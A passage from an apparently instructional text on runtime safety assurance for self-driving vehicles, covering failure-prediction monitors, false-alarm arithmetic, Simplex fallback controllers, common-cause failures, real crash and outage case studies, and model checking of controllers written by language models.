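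If the two assumptions in the example have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 and are independent, the probability that both hold is their product, 0.855. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.90. Ruchkin and colleagues also define a measure of calibration error that counts only overestimates, because overconfidence is the dangerous mistake. They tested the method on a car that has to climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle, both with neural network controllers. The combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations.

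An alarm from such a monitor means that the proof may no longer apply. Ruchkin and colleagues contrast this with an out-of-distribution alarm about a stop sign, where it is unclear how far the alarm undermines a guarantee against collisions. But a broken assumption does not always lead to an accident. If the proof assumed a sensor with no noise, the alarm would sound constantly on a real vehicle. The assumptions must be loose enough to hold most of the time but strict enough for the proof to work.

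### Enlil's behaviour oracle

Langford's behaviour oracle learns from examples of conditions in which the detector does badly. It contains four sub-networks, which process a camera image in turn:

1. The interference isolation sub-network separates the disturbance, such as streaks of rain, from the rest of the image.
2. The feature extraction sub-network reduces the disturbance to a set of features.
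3. The context regression sub-network uses the features to estimate the parameters of the condition, such as the angle, density and intensity of the rain.
4. The behaviour classification sub-network predicts from these parameters how the detector will perform.

The training examples come from Enlil's archives of artificial weather. Langford trains the fourth sub-network first and freezes it, then trains the whole oracle to estimate the parameters. This keeps the features focused on the weather. It also means the oracle predicts the average effect of such weather on the detector, not whether the detector has missed someone in the current image.

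The oracle sorts contexts by the three outcomes that Enlil searched for. In category 1, overall recall falls by more than 5%. Category 2 covers the remaining contexts in which recall for pedestrians falls by more than 1%. Category 3 covers the rest, which count as harmless. The rover's oracle uses different categories. The table gives the percentage of contexts that the oracle classified correctly after training on the largest archives, of 1,200 contexts each. Guessing would score about 33%.

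| Dataset and condition | General loss (1) | Pedestrian loss (2) | Harmless (3) | Mean | Mean after training on random contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, fog | 98.5 | 90.1 | 76.4 | 88.3 | 63.4 |
| KITTI, lens flare | 85.0 | 75.3 | 84.5 | 81.6 | 70.0 |
| KITTI, raindrop on lens | 89.3 | 79.2 | 88.3 | 85.6 | 77.5 |
| KITTI, rainfall | 89.7 | 73.3 | 27.3 | 63.4 | 57.6 |
| Waymo, fog | 97.8 | 81.1 | 76.4 | 85.1 | 79.8 |
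| Waymo, lens flare | 80.4 | 40.3 | 80.3 | 67.0 | 51.4 |
| Waymo, raindrop on lens | 77.0 | 52.8 | 88.4 | 72.8 | 63.3 |
| Waymo, rainfall | 82.1 | 60.7 | 36.0 | 59.6 | 49.4 |

In every row of the table, Enlil's contexts produced a better oracle than random contexts did. If the vehicle responds to both harmful categories, the oracle is somewhat safer than it appears from the table, because it still raises an alarm when it confuses category 1 with category 2.

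The oracle was weakest on rainfall. On KITTI, it recognised only 27.3% of the harmless rainfall contexts as harmless, so it would raise a false alarm in nearly three quarters of them. More examples of the same kind hardly helped, since the figure was already 26.5% with an archive of 300 contexts, but for fog the same increase raised accuracy on pedestrian loss from 34.2% to 90.1%. An oracle trained on random rainfall contexts had the opposite problem, recognising 71.5% of harmless contexts but only 4.7% of those that affected mainly pedestrians.

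All these figures come from artificial weather generated by the same functions as the training examples. Langford also tried the oracle on two photographs with real raindrops. It correctly warned of trouble in both, but two photographs are far too few to estimate its accuracy in real rain.

### Newer monitors

Langford's results date from 2021. Some newer monitors try to predict whether the detector has missed something in an individual image, which is harder than recognising weather in which it usually performs poorly.

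Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compare a person detector's internal features with a representation of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision model. They train a network to make the two representations similar when the detector has found every person in the image and different when it has missed somebody. The monitor rejects the image if the angle between the representations is too large.

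On ordinary photographs, this monitor reached an AUROC of 0.929, while three out-of-distribution methods scored between 0.525 and 0.543 on the same task. This strongly supports Guérin and colleagues' argument that a detector's errors on familiar images have little to do with novelty. The comparison is not entirely fair, because only the new monitor learned from examples of the detector's failures. However, a simpler network that learned from such examples using only DINO's description also did worse than the new monitor.

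Zimmermann and colleagues set the alarm threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5% on familiar images. The detector found 64.3% of the people overall, but 84.5% in the images that the monitor accepted. In photographs of rain, snow and fog, the improvement was much smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. In their conclusion, Zimmermann and colleagues also claim about 85% for new visual domains, but their results average 34.2% across the six they tested, which include cartoons and sketches.

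TRIM, a monitor developed by Yatbaz and colleagues, tracks the internal activity of a lidar detector over several frames and predicts whether the detector has missed a road user in a corridor up to 50 metres ahead. Its AUROC is 0.704. To catch 90% of the frames with a miss, it has to raise false alarms in 64% of the frames without a miss, and to catch 95%, in 76%. Yatbaz and colleagues present it as a supporting signal that needs little computation but cannot assure safety by itself.

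### Why most alarms can be false

The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how often trouble occurs. Suppose that 1% of contexts are harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of these but also raises an alarm in 10% of harmless ones. In 10,000 contexts:

- 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 90 of them.
- 9,900 are harmless, and the monitor raises an alarm in 990 of them.

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms (about 8%) are correct. For half of all alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9%.

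The monitor is still useful for safety, because only 10 of the 8,920 contexts without an alarm are harmful. That is about one in 890, compared with one in 100 across all contexts. But it also triggers about eleven unnecessary responses for every necessary one. That may be acceptable if the response is to slow down a little, but passengers would not tolerate so many emergency stops.

With a false-alarm rate of 73%, as the oracle had for harmless rainfall on KITTI, the same calculation shows that about 1.2% of alarms would be correct. An alarm would then provide almost no information, since 1% of contexts are harmful anyway. TRIM's test data contain far more failures, with a miss in 15% of frames. At the setting that catches 90% of these misses, TRIM raises an alarm in 68% of all frames, and about 20% of the alarms are correct.

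AUROC hides this problem because it does not depend on how common the bad cases are. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, recommends also reporting the area under the precision-recall curve when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, so this measure falls when false alarms far outnumber correct ones.

Successive camera images are nearly identical, so a monitor that is wrong about one will probably be wrong about the next. Waiting for several alarms in a row is therefore likely to remove fewer false alarms than it would if the monitor's mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, requiring three alarms in a row would cut the false-alarm rate in the example from 10% to 0.1%, while the monitor would still catch 73% of harmful contexts. About 88% of alarms would then be correct. In one version of TRIM, however, using eight frames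 instead of one raised the AUROC only from 0.679 to 0.697.

### Who monitors the monitor?

The most serious objection to the behaviour oracle is that it is also a trained network, so it has the same problem as the component it monitors. Langford trained a separate oracle for each condition. If it snows, the rainfall oracle can only classify the snow as one of the three categories of rain. The "unknown" status that Zheng and colleagues want components to report would help only if the oracle could detect when it applies. A second monitor could check the oracle, but that monitor and any added after it would also have been trained on a limited set of conditions.

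According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, out-of-distribution detectors that learn from examples of unfamiliar images are likely to do very well on the kinds of images they were trained to reject and fail on others.

Zimmermann and colleagues try to avoid this by making an alarm the default. Two random vectors with 64 components are almost always nearly at right angles, so an image that neither network can process meaningfully should produce a large angle and therefore an alarm. This protection is incomplete. In cartoons, the detector found only 19.3% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 13.2% across all images. Unfamiliar images evidently do not always produce vectors random enough to trigger the alarm.

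Some monitors do not need examples of failure. Distance methods learn only from familiar data, so engineers do not have to list the conditions they should reject, but these methods cannot detect differences that the features do not record. Engineers can also use a check that involves no learning, which avoids adding another learned component that itself needs monitoring. For example, a rule could raise an alarm whenever the lidar's range falls below the braking distance. Engineers can inspect and verify this rule, and it would work in snow, smoke or dust without their having to specify those conditions. It would not help when the detector labels a delivery robot as a cyclist in perfect visibility.

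Reasonable confidence requires an estimate of how often the monitor fails in conditions that are new to it, not a monitor that recognises every possible condition, so the objection is not decisive. Developers can make this estimate by withholding some conditions from training and then testing the monitor on them. Guérin and colleagues describe tests in which researchers remove certain classes of object from the training data of both the network and its monitor, then use those classes as the unfamiliar input. The vehicle's developers could similarly train an oracle on fog, rain and lens flare together and test it on snow.

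A good result on withheld conditions is evidence about an unforeseen condition only if the unforeseen one is no harder to recognise. The existing results are mixed. Zimmermann and colleagues trained their monitor on ordinary photographs and tested it on six other kinds of image, and its average AUROC fell from 0.929 to 0.803. That is well above guessing, but a vehicle relying on such a monitor would still enter some unfamiliar contexts without an alarm.

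## Countermeasures and how much confidence they add

An alarm protects people only if the vehicle responds to it. Suppose the behaviour oracle correctly predicts that fog has made the detector unreliable. The vehicle is still moving through the fog at 15 metres per second and may fail to detect the next pedestrian. The fourth premise of the argument for confidence is that a countermeasure will then keep the vehicle's behaviour acceptable.

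### What the vehicle can do

| Countermeasure | Example for the vehicle in fog | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Use another sensor or component | Find obstacles with radar instead of the camera | The replacement copes with the conditions that defeated the original |
| Slow down | Drive at 5 m/s | The vehicle can stop within the distance at which it notices obstacles |
| Filter actions (shielding) | Block any command that would leave too little room to brake | The filter has the right positions for the obstacles |
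| Switch to a verified controller | Give control to a simple braking program | The switch happens early enough |
| Stop | Pull over, or stop in the lane | The place where it stops is safe |
| Hand over to a person | Alert the driver or a remote operator | Somebody is available and can take over in time |
| Restrict where the system may operate | Cancel trips through the valley on foggy mornings | Somebody can predict the excluded contexts |

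Langford's rover slows down in dust and stops in glare. Langford later combined behaviour oracles with detectors retrained for difficult conditions in a demonstration on the rover. Switching to such a detector helps only if the retraining works in real weather, and training on artificial fog alone did not improve Mohamed and Huang's detectors in real fog.

Restricting operation, as Waymo did when it withdrew its cars from freeways, takes effect before the vehicle encounters the context, so it doesn't depend on a quick reaction.

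### The distance needed to stop

Most of the other countermeasures depend on having enough room. A vehicle covers some distance while its software and brakes react, and more while it slows down:

d = vt + v² / 2a

Here v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. At 15 m/s, with a 0.5-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the vehicle travels 7.5 metres before it starts to slow and another 18.75 metres before it stops, for a total of 26.25 metres.

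If fog hides a pedestrian until they are 20 metres away, a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s hits them at about 8.7 m/s (31 km/h). From 12.7 m/s, it could just have stopped in time. Slowing down is effective because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The vehicle needs only 13.3 metres to stop from 10 m/s and 4.6 metres from 5 m/s.

Nobody knows all the inputs exactly. On a slippery road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², the stopping distance from 15 m/s rises to 45 metres. If the vehicle takes ten images a second and responds only after three monitor alarms in a row, waiting for the two extra images adds another 3 metres.

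### Simplex and shielding

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, makes this kind of calculation part of the running system. It pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can verify. It works as follows:

1. Engineers build a simple fallback controller, such as one that only brakes. From a model of the vehicle, they prove that it prevents a collision from every state in a certain set. These are the recoverable states.
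2. In normal operation, the learned controller drives.
3. At each check, the monitor works out which states the vehicle could reach before the next check.
4. If all of them are recoverable, the learned controller stays in control.
5. If any of them is not, the monitor gives control to the fallback.
6. When the vehicle is well inside the recoverable set again, the learned controller may resume.

The switch must happen while the fallback can still keep the system safe. This is the central condition of Simplex, and it is why the monitor has to look ahead. For a stationary obstacle, a vehicle at 15 m/s is in a recoverable state as long as it has at least 26.25 metres left. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle moves 1.5 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch as soon as the distance is less than 27.75 metres. (The margin has to be slightly larger if the learned controller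 could accelerate in that tenth of a second.)

If the vehicle starts in a recoverable state, it provably stays in one whatever the learned controller does, which is the design's main attraction. The fallback does not have to drive well. According to Zheng and colleagues, it is deliberately less capable so that engineers can analyse it.

The proof holds only if the model of the brakes and the road is correct and the monitor has accurate information about the vehicle's state. If distance estimates can be up to 20% too high, as in the earlier perception contract, the monitor has to switch at an estimate of 33.3 metres instead of 27.75. This kind of margin does not help if the perception system misses a pedestrian altogether.

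A shield checks individual actions and leaves the learned controller in charge. Suppose an obstacle is 40 metres ahead, the vehicle is moving at 15 m/s, and the planner chooses one action for the next second.

| Action | Speed afterwards | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Shield's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 17 m/s | 24 m | 32.6 m | Block |
| Keep the same speed | 15 m/s | 25 m | 26.25 m | Block |
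| Brake at 2 m/s² | 13 m/s | 26 m | 20.6 m | Permit |

With a shield, passengers feel gentle braking where Simplex might have made an emergency stop a moment later. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining the two, so that the shield corrects individual actions and the system switches to the fallback when an assumption behind the learned controller fails or a correction is no longer enough.

### When the detector and its monitor fail together

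The fallback also depends on the monitor to trigger it. Since the detector and its monitor may not fail independently, multiplying their failure rates can greatly understate the risk.

Suppose 1% of contexts are foggy. The detector fails in 10% of foggy contexts and 0.01% of others. The monitor misses 50% of the detector's failures in fog and 0.5% of them elsewhere.

| | Fog | Other contexts | All contexts |
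|---|---|---|---|
| Share of contexts | 1% | 99% | 100% |
| Detector fails | 10% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Monitor would miss a failure | 50% | 0.5% | 0.995% |
| Detector fails and monitor misses it | 5% | 0.00005% | 0.05% |

A developer might test the monitor by simulating detector failures across all kinds of contexts in their natural proportions, and find an average miss rate of 0.995%. Multiplying this by the detector's failure rate gives one undetected failure in about 91,000 contexts. The true rate is one in about 2,000, 46 times higher.

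The example assumes that the two components fail independently within each kind of weather. Their failures are correlated overall only because fog makes both components worse, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Fog accounts for 99.9% of the undetected failures, so making the monitor perfect in all other weather would hardly reduce the risk, while cutting the share of failures it misses in fog from half to a quarter would almost halve it.

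Multiplying the detector's failure rate by the monitor's miss rate gives the right answer if the developer uses the miss rate for the contexts where the detector fails, which is about 46%, not 1%. Measuring that rate takes many real failures in their natural proportions, and a good detector produces few. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) therefore advises developers not to assume independence and to base estimates of correlation on experimental data where possible.

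They still recommend diversity. If a radar-based monitor missed only 1% of the detector's failures in fog, the vehicle would have about 1/48 as many undetected failures as with the original monitor. A second camera network would probably help much less, because fog would affect its images too.

### A guard that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), however, explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that under certain conditions engineers can multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. One of them had helped assess the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary system ran about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was required to fail at most once per thousand demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, and either system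 could shut down the reactor.

For two ordinary channels A and B, the probability that both fail on a random demand is

p(A) × p(B) + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance term is positive if demands that are difficult for A also tend to be difficult for B. In the fog example, it makes up 98% of the total.

But a channel as simple as Sizewell's secondary system may have no design faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby therefore use the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Their argument runs as follows:

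1. If B is perfect, the system never fails on a demand. So the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is perfect is a fact about its whole design, not about the present demand. Once the two probabilities are fixed, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails this time.
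4. The probability that the system fails is therefore at most p(A fails) × p(B is imperfect).

Suppose the vehicle has a simple braking guard with a 1% chance of being imperfect. With the detector's failure rate of 0.11%, the bound is about one failure in 91,000 contexts, the same figure that multiplication wrongly gave for the learned monitor. The 1% means something different in each case, because the learned monitor certainly misses some failures, mostly in fog, while the simple guard has a 99% chance of never missing one.

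Assessors also have doubts that affect both channels. If A fails in testing, for instance, the developers may have misunderstood the requirements for B as well. Littlewood and Rushby collect these doubts in a separate term, C:

p(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p(A fails) × p(B is imperfect)

They consider 1 in 100,000 a plausible and cautious value for C. With 1 in 1,000 for A and 1 in 100 for B, the bound (A × B + C) is about 2 in 100,000. Improving both channels to 1 in 10,000 would cut A × B to 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of C. Improving the channels further would therefore add almost no confidence.

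The guard counts as perfect only if its sensors and code together meet the real safety need, not just the written specification. If a lidar guard is known to fail in fog, the probability that it is imperfect is 1, and the bound is no better than the detector's own failure rate. The lidar-range rule described earlier could restore the claim if it also made the vehicle slow down. A trained monitor with a measured error rate can't qualify as perfect.

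Shared faults occur in practice. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two computers for controlling its fuel pumps and used whichever was healthier. The chosen computer issued the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel and generated a warning. The aircraft's warning computer ignored it because it accepted such warnings only when both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to the same mistaken idea of how to judge a control computer's health. They suspect that the designers restricted the warning to avoid false alarms.

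A guard that can stop a vehicle in an emergency can also stop it needlessly. The guard's benefit depends on how often emergencies occur, but false activations can happen at any time. Suppose the vehicle needs its guard once in 10,000 hours, and the guard brakes needlessly once in 100 hours. It then makes 100 needless stops for every emergency. If one in 200 of these stops causes a rear-end collision as bad as the one the guard prevents in an emergency, these collisions cancel half the guard's benefit.

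### Trusting the component or its guards

Some engineers put most of their effort into making the learned component itself trustworthy, for example with more robust training or formal verification. Others prefer to surround it with guards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) defend the second approach in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Classical assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for learned ones. They would therefore trust learned components as little as possible and guard them with layers of simpler systems, some of which engineers can assure by conventional means.

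In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) object that attention tends to move from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" as systems contain more learned parts. They think it should move the other way.

Zheng and colleagues largely agree. Their Foundation Model Assurance Stack is a proposed architecture for machines that contain large general-purpose models. These models may interpret a scene or propose a plan, but they must output an explicit description of objects, positions and relations that ordinary software can check. Tests find the conditions in which the models fail and help to set the thresholds for intervention. Verification supplies monitors and safety limits, which a Simplex layer enforces during operation. Zheng and colleagues want to verify small components where possible, but they regard verifying unrestricted general-purpose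 models as a distant goal and think these machines can be deployed before it is reached. The stack is a research agenda, so there are no test results for it as a whole.

The difficulty for this side is that guards need information about the world. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that every interactive system needs an accurate model of its surroundings, and that a self-driving car builds this model with learned perception whose accuracy nobody can assure. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. If perception omits a pedestrian from the description of the scene, the vehicle can hit that pedestrian even when every later step is formally correct.

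Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that both approaches are necessary. When a guard must use learned perception, they would reduce the trust it requires, for example by using diverse components or dividing the operational design domain into many small ones ("micro-ODDs").

Guards also stop only what they have been built to detect. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) tested this on AI coding agents, where the dangerous action was writing to a file. A strict guard blocked the action if any mandatory check failed, while a scoring guard added up weighted warning signs and blocked it only if the total reached a threshold. With weights and a threshold taken from a published example, the scoring guard let through 56 of 63 faults, because a single serious warning could not reach the threshold. After tuning in hindsight, it did as well as the strict guard. But on new cases, written by another company's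 model without knowledge of the checks, both guards let through 35 of 79 faults. No check existed for those faults, so the rule for combining checks made no difference. The cases were synthetic, and the proportion missed could be quite different for vehicles.

Whether to put more effort into guards or into the learned component depends on the requirement. A simple guard with lidar or radar can do a lot to prevent collisions with solid objects. But to keep out of a closed freeway lane, the vehicle has to recognize that a row of cones marks the closure. That usually requires learned perception, and when it does, the quality of the learned component matters however many guards surround it.

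With a better component, the guards also have to act less often. In the fog example, halving the detector's failure rate in fog reduces undetected failures by as much as halving the monitor's miss rate there, and it leads to fewer interventions. But Bloomfield and colleagues note that some vision systems may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for road safety. They are more hopeful about learned planners.

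### The Cruise pullover

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour (30 km/h), according to Smart Cities Dive, ran over her and stopped. It then started to pull over to the side of the road, its countermeasure for getting out of traffic after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

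According to Cruise's recall document, published by NHTSA, the car either pulled over or stayed where it was after a collision, depending on factors such as the location of the impact, its apparent severity and the other road users involved. The software could wrongly make the car pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it.

Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the root causes. Exponent found several perception errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*:

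- The car classified the frontal impact as a side collision.
- It had an error in its estimated location and did not recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.
- One camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her.

The sensors themselves worked. Fox Business also reports that the woman had fallen out of view of the lidar the car used to detect objects.

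The car had already halted, and staying in place would have been much better than pulling over. The pullover was dangerous because the car had to move again while relying on perception that had just misread the situation. Guards are supposed to require less information than the component they protect, but this one required the location of the impact, the car's position and what was underneath the car. A rule to stay put after any impact that might involve a person would require far less. It would also leave more cars blocking traffic after minor collisions, which is presumably why Cruise had programmed the car to pull over.

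Human supervision did not prevent the dragging either. According to The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian*, one remote operator saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. It is unclear whether either could have intervened. If the car averaged half the top speed it reached during the dragging, it covered the 20 feet in about three and a half seconds.

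### The San Francisco power cut

A countermeasure can also fail because too many vehicles need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis froze and caused traffic jams (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025).

The cars' software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote operator to confirm that it may go. CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025) reprints Waymo's statement that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests. The backlog delayed some responses, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves, according to Smart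 Cities Dive (2025).

Suppose a fleet of cars normally makes 100 requests for human help an hour and its operators can answer 300. If a power cut leads to 600 requests in an hour, 300 cars are still waiting at the end of it, and the next car to ask will wait an hour. Planning for average demand plus a margin works well on an ordinary day, when the cars' requests are largely independent. A power cut removes that independence because it is a common cause, in this case affecting the supply of human help instead of a sensor.

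Each waiting car was probably acceptable on its own, since a stationary car at a dark junction is unlikely to hurt anyone, but many of them together can block a street that an ambulance needs. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, describe a similar problem in telecommunications, where one controller may raise throughput by using more resources while another saves energy by removing them. Each decision can be reasonable on its own, yet the combination can be harmful. They argue that run-time assurance such as Simplex has to cover these interactions as well as the individual controllers. For the taxis, that would mean a requirement for the whole fleet, such as a limit on how many cars may stop in one district.

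After the power cut, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) announced software that gives the cars more information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures. If the cars now request confirmation less often, the queue of requests will be shorter, but more crossings will depend on the software alone. Records showing that operators almost never overruled a car at a dark signal would help to justify the change. The 7,000 crossings are also useful evidence, although they all come from one day in one city and operators confirmed some of them.

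In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, who teaches computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should require a company that mishandles a blackout to prove that it can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power, block roads and disrupt mobile networks at the same time, and some cars might then be unable to reach an operator at all.

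### Handing over to a driver

A driver in the vehicle can respond without a network connection but needs time to react. If the driver takes three seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, a vehicle moving at 15 m/s covers 45 metres in that time and 63.75 metres in total before it stops, compared with 26.25 metres for the automatic fallback.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows the danger of a late warning. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the timeline established by the US National Transportation Safety Board. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (20 m/s) and first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent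 only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent unnecessary emergency stops. The safety driver had been looking down, looked up about a second before the impact and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before it.

With the braking and delay used earlier, a car at 20 m/s needs about 43 metres to stop, which it covers in 2.2 seconds at full speed. The car was more than 110 metres from the woman when it first detected her, but only about 24 metres away when the software recognised the emergency, about a second after the recoverable state had ended. No fallback, human or automatic, could then have stopped the car in time, although immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 15 m/s.

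The crash shows that a driver's presence is weak evidence for the fourth premise unless the developers also show that the driver will be watching and will have enough time to take over. One crash cannot show how often drivers fail to do so, and a more attentive driver might have seen the woman without any warning.

Zabolotnii proposes that AI agents treat human review as an option only while a qualified person can complete it before the deadline. Otherwise, the system must wait in a safe state or stop. This rule would also suit vehicles. A vehicle would alert its driver early and keep the automatic stop in reserve. If it detected a fog bank 200 metres ahead while travelling at 15 m/s, it could give the driver about 11.5 seconds to take over and still stop before the fog if nobody responded.

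## Checking the adaptation decision itself

A self-adaptive system can make a bad decision even when its detector, monitor and fallback all work. Suppose the vehicle correctly detects fog in the valley, and its managing system chooses a detour that leads past a school as the pupils are leaving. No component has failed, but a collision may be more likely than it was in the fog. Premise 5 of the argument for confidence, that each adaptation decision preserves the requirements, therefore needs its own evidence.

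### Run-time probabilistic model checking

One way to check a decision is to calculate its likely consequences before carrying it out. The managing system keeps a Markov model, which gives the probability of moving from one system state to another. Many of these probabilities are unknown before deployment or change afterwards, so the managing system has to keep them up to date. Radu Calinescu and colleagues argued for such run-time checks in 2012. ENTRUST, a method for building assurance cases, uses the results of these checks as evidence.

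A typical check has four steps:

1. Update the model's probabilities from recent observations.
2. For each available configuration, compute the probability of meeting each requirement.
3. Reject every configuration that falls short of a requirement.
4. Choose the best of the rest, such as the fastest.

Suppose the vehicle has to drive 5 kilometres through fog, and the probability of arriving without a collision must be at least 0.999. In each kilometre, an obstacle appears in its path with probability q. The vehicle notices the obstacle too late with probability m, which depends on its speed. The probability of arriving without a collision is then (1 − qm)⁵.

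On earlier trips the vehicle met 2 obstacles in 100 kilometres, so q is 0.02. Today it has met 6 in 20 kilometres. Pooling the two records gives 8 in 120, which raises q to about 0.067.

| Speed | Chance of noticing an obstacle too late | Safe arrival, old q | Safe arrival, updated q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 2% | 0.9980 (reject) | 0.9934 (reject) |
| 5 m/s | 0.5% | 0.9995 | 0.9983 (reject) |
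| 3 m/s | 0.1% | 0.9999 | 0.9997 |

With the old value, the managing system would choose 5 m/s, the fastest speed that passes. With the updated value, it has to slow to 3 m/s, although neither the fog nor the detector has changed.

Realistic models are too large to work out by hand, so model checkers such as PRISM calculate the probability for each state from those of the states that can follow it, and repeat this until the values settle. Statistical model checking is faster. It simulates many runs of the model, but gives only an estimate, with a margin of error and a confidence level.

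### Rule lists written by a language model

The check also lets engineers use controllers from an untrusted source. In October 2026, Arya and colleagues had language models write controllers and used PRISM to decide which to deploy. Their main example is the slipping robot on a grid described earlier, which has to avoid a moving obstacle. A controller that worked on one map may fail when the robot is given a new one.

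A controller here is an ordered list of rules, and the robot follows the first rule that permits at least one move. One rule permits any move that brings the robot closer to its next goal, as long as the move does not hit a wall or the obstacle, enter a goal out of order, or risk a slip onto the obstacle's path or into a later goal. The rules refer to features such as "closer" and "risky" instead of particular squares, so the same list can work on maps of different sizes.

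Before each run, the managing system goes through the following steps:

1. It builds a PRISM model of the new map and tests the current rule list on it. If the list meets every requirement, the robot keeps it.
2. If the list fails, the system tests the other lists in its library and switches to the best one that passes.
3. If none passes, a language model writes a new list. PRISM tests each attempt, and the language model receives a report of where it failed.
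4. If the final list passes, the robot uses it and the system adds it to the library. Otherwise, the system postpones the run.

In the earlier worked example, one list scored 0.793 on reaching the second place before the third, below the threshold of 0.8. No stored list passed either, so the language model wrote the list that scored 0.822. PRISM computes a lower and an upper bound on each probability, and the system accepts a list only if the less favourable bound meets the threshold.

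One early list of rules had only a 0.187 probability of avoiding the moving obstacle on the way to the first goal, where the requirement was 0.7. The failure report included the rule responsible and a square where it allowed a move with a 15% risk of slipping into the obstacle. In its next answer, the language model gave that rule a new condition that excludes risky moves on every map.

Arya and colleagues generated lists from small maps and tested them on maps the language models had not seen, most of them larger. The table shows the share of these maps on which each kind of controller passed every requirement. "Patterned grids" are maps that follow a common layout, such as rooms joined by doors.

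| Controller | Random grids | Patterned grids |
|---|---|---|
| Rule lists by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91.3% | 89.4% |
| Rule lists by GPT-6 Luna | 84.9% | 68.1% |
| Rule lists by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.1% | 94.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.0% | 60.2% |
| Decision trees with the same features | 57.7% | 59.7% |

In the main results, Claude Haiku 5.5's lists passed on about 90% of the unseen maps, compared with at most 77% for the other methods. Much of this success depended on PRISM's feedback. On random grids, the language model's first answer passed on 76% of maps, and starting afresh many times without feedback raised this only to 77%.

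At 90% coverage, the list fails the check on 10% of maps, and the robot then has to switch to another list, generate a new one or wait. These failures don't make one run in ten unsafe, because the system never uses a list that fails the check. A delivery vehicle can wait if it is still in its depot, but it needs a fallback once it is on the road.

The method did much worse on a version of Pac-Man that required keeping the probability of being caught at or below 0.56. No controller of any kind passed on games longer than 20 steps. In the 50-step game, even the best possible strategy would keep that probability only 0.009 below the threshold.

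Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, and generating a new one took 808 seconds. The alternative, having PRISM compute a strategy directly for each new map, took 15 to 103 times as long as checking a stored list on the grids, but was still faster than generating a new list. Generating a list therefore saves time only if the robot reuses it. On patterned grids, reuse made up for the generation time after about nine maps of 10 × 10 squares, or three of 14 × 14. Reuse was common in three sequences with 36 runs in total, where the initial libraries alone served 30 or 31 runs, and generating new lists raised this to 34 or 35.

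Meeting every requirement on a list also guarantees less than it may seem to, because PRISM checks each one separately. If one requirement holds in 80% of runs and another in 70%, both can meet their thresholds even though half of all runs violate one or the other. Developers who need both to hold in the same run have to state that as a separate requirement.

### Building the detector's errors into the model

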